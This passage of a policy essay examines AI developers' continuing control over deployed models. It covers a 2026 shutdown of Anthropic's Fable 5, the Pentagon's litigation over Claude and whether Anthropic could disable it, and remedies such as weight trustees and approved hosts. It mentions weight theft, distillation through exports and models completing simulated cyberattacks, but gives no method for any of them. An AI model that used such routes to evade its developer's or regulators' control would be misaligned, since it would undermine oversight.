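Because of these differences, the figures of 500 and 750 can't be used to estimate the size of the effect for AI. A regulator should look at how many developers offer a comparable model, whether any of them publishes its weights, and how long customers keep using an old version.

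### What customers lost in June 2026

Price is only part of the problem, because customers who rent a model can also lose access to it overnight, as Anthropic's customers did after the export-control order. Elly Rostoum points out in an opinion article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that they had no warning or transition period.

People who defend software lost a useful tool. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, reports that the company's Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs in a single release with the help of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. An attacker who already knew of a flaw could still exploit it while defenders waited to regain access.

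The damage was probably limited, because few customers could have built much on Fable 5 in three days and the order did not cover Anthropic's earlier models.

Neither Legion LegalTech's lawsuit nor the security experts' open letter restored access immediately. Rostoum argues that allied governments have learned that relying on American AI leaves them "at the mercy of a dependency", but she names no government that changed its plans as a result.

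Companies also worry that they couldn't stop a model they rent. Nikki Bhargava, the lawyer interviewed by TechTarget, says some companies already ask AI suppliers for a contractual right to their own kill switch, because they can't unplug a machine in someone else's building. Such a right places little burden on the developer, and it would better protect the customer from a malfunctioning agent without weakening anyone else's control.

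### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon worried that a supplier might choose to withhold its model. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon then gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude.

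Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Two courts examined this fear under different laws and reached different results.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) rejected the idea that Anthropic could reach into military systems. The company had given unrebutted evidence that once the military has deployed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. Anthropic's limits on use exist only in the contract, and a deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it.

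By August the government had largely dropped the claim that Anthropic had a back door and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company. The court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 law on government purchasing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no kill switch, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The Pentagon needs those versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority read the law as covering the risk that anyone, whatever their motive, might manipulate a product so that it fails to work.

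Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deliberate and deceptive sabotage, and did not cover a supplier that openly enforces the limits in its contract. She warned that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as still open in November.

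The majority's argument about dependence is right, whether or not its reading of the law is. A customer that holds its own copy is safe from a sudden shutdown, but models age quickly, so within months it depends on the developer again for a newer version. Handing over the weights therefore reduces dependence less than it first appears to.

The ruling also exposes developers to conflicting government demands. A continuing-control condition would require Anthropic to keep the same power that the Pentagon accused it of having. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) supported the government in the appeal, arguing that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter its technology is a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Under that argument, a developer could lose its military customers because it obeyed its safety regulator. Exempting military copies from the condition would help, but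 the developer would still train the next version.

The dispute is also good evidence of what customers do when a supplier becomes risky. Several agencies cut off access to Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries or questions, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that some members had to re-engineer products. Customers could leave because other developers had comparable models, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers.

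### Concentrated control or open release

Critics of continuing control argue that it concentrates power. If hospitals, banks and governments rely on a few models, the companies that control those models can favour some customers and punish others. A government can then put pressure on everyone who uses AI by pressuring only a few companies. Krikorian calls the decision to cut off access a single point of failure, and describes the June shutdown as a new instrument of state power.

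Both disputes of 2026 support the part of this argument that concerns governments. They are weaker evidence that developers will abuse their control for profit. Even United, which dominated its market for decades, earned about the same return as other makers of durable equipment, and Wyzanski did not consider its practices predatory. But he still thought its power was worth limiting, and an AI developer could do more harm with similar power than a maker of shoe machines could.

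The usual reply is that open release gives dangerous abilities to people nobody can stop. A company that abuses its control can lose a lawsuit or its permission to operate, but nobody can take back published weights. Open release also does less to equalise power than its supporters hope, because a company with a million chips gains much more from the same weights than a person with one.

Krikorian answers that the abilities are spreading anyway. Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore had no monopoly on the ability, but OpenAI also controls access to its model, so the result is weak evidence about open release. His better evidence is that two Chinese developers published strong coding models around the time of the June order, though he accepts they may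 not have matched Mythos.

He also argues that openness helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders are more numerous and better coordinated. His own figures cast doubt on this. By late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had repaired 97 of them, or about 6%. Most of the flaws were not ready-made attacks, but if defenders can find flaws much faster than they can repair them, giving everyone the same model at once leaves attackers many unrepaired flaws to target. An initial period of restricted access, as with Mythos Preview, reduces that risk.

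The case for requiring developers to keep control of their models is stronger for the most dangerous abilities, but the objections grow as one developer gets further ahead of the others. Customers and governments have choices when ten companies each control a comparable model, but not when one company's model is far better than the rest. A regulator should therefore make the strictest limits on market power a condition of the leading developer's approval.

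### Remedies and the safety they give up

A regulator can reduce customers' dependence without making the developer sell its model. The table shows how far each remedy helps with three threats.

| Remedy | Government orders a shutdown | Developer raises prices or worsens terms | Developer withdraws the model or fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Not in an emergency | Gives customers time to leave | Helps while the developer can still pay its bills |
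| Fallback version | Helps if the order doesn't cover that version | Little help, as the supplier is the same | Helps if someone else can run it |
| Portability | Helps if another supplier is available | Helps | Helps |
| Several approved hosts | No help, as every host must obey | Hosts compete on their own charges, but not on the developer's fee | Helps if the hosts may carry on alone |
| Trustee holding the weights | No help | Helps if the trustee may license other hosts | Helps |
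| End date for the condition | Helps only after the weights are public | Helps after that date | Helps after that date |

Developers should have to give customers notice before retiring a model for commercial reasons, but not before stopping one for safety. Six months would suit many business customers, but the developer would have to keep monitoring and protecting a model it would otherwise have switched off, and attackers would have longer to find its weaknesses. A developer could also avoid giving notice by calling a commercial decision a safety measure. The regulator should require a written reason and check it after the model is stopped, so that the check never delays a real emergency stop.

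Keeping an older version as a fallback protects well against a fault in an update. But it reduces safety somewhat, because old versions often have weaker safeguards and a banned user may try to reach the model through them. If every version has the same fault, the fallback has to stop too. A fallback from a different developer therefore protects a hospital better, even if it performs slightly worse.

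Portability means that customers can take their work to another supplier. For this they need their prompts, records, test results and training examples in a form that other models can use, but not the model's weights. Portability reduces safety less than the other remedies do, but a customer can use exported answers to distil the model. The developer should therefore be able to check unusually large exports before releasing them.

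Customers also need contracts that let them leave, and the United decree is a good template. Suppose a company pays $100,000 a month under a five-year contract and wants to leave after one year. Without a cap, it might owe the remaining $4.8 million. If the regulator capped the charge for leaving early at three months' payments, as the decree did, the company would owe $300,000. The cap should be the same whether or not the customer is moving to a competitor.

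The decree also barred United from refusing a customer without good cause, and United had to prove the cause. An AI developer with a dominant model could have a similar duty. But if it had to gather proof before turning away a suspicious customer, it would sometimes act too late. It should be free to refuse first and justify the refusal within a few days.

Approving several hosts protects customers when one cloud company fails or drops the model, but it also gives thieves more places to steal the weights from. If each host had a 2% chance a year of having the weights stolen, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft across five hosts would be 9.6% a year. A shutdown is also complete only when the slowest host has finished. Two or three well-protected hosts are probably enough for most models.

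A trustee would be an independent organisation that keeps an encrypted copy of the model's weights. If the developer abandoned its customers, or broke the regulator's rules on fair terms, the trustee could let an approved host run the model. This adds one more copy to steal, and someone might press the trustee to restart a model that the developer had stopped for a good reason. Both risks are smaller if the key is split among the developer, the trustee and the regulator, so that using it takes two of them. The trustee and the regulator could then act together against an abusive developer. Customers would still have to trust the regulator not to use the trustee to pursue its own aims.

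An end date stops the condition from outliving its purpose, as parts of IBM's settlement did. The surest way to do this is to have the condition lapse on a set date, perhaps two years after release, unless the regulator shows that it is still needed. However, if an understaffed regulator missed the deadline, a dangerous model could become free to publish by accident. Lapsing should therefore end only the duties that the regulator could impose again, such as reporting and drills. Publishing the weights should require a new decision, based on tests of the open models then available. If those models can already do the same harm, publication would add little risk of misuse, but customers would have to find and fix any malfunction in their copies themselves.
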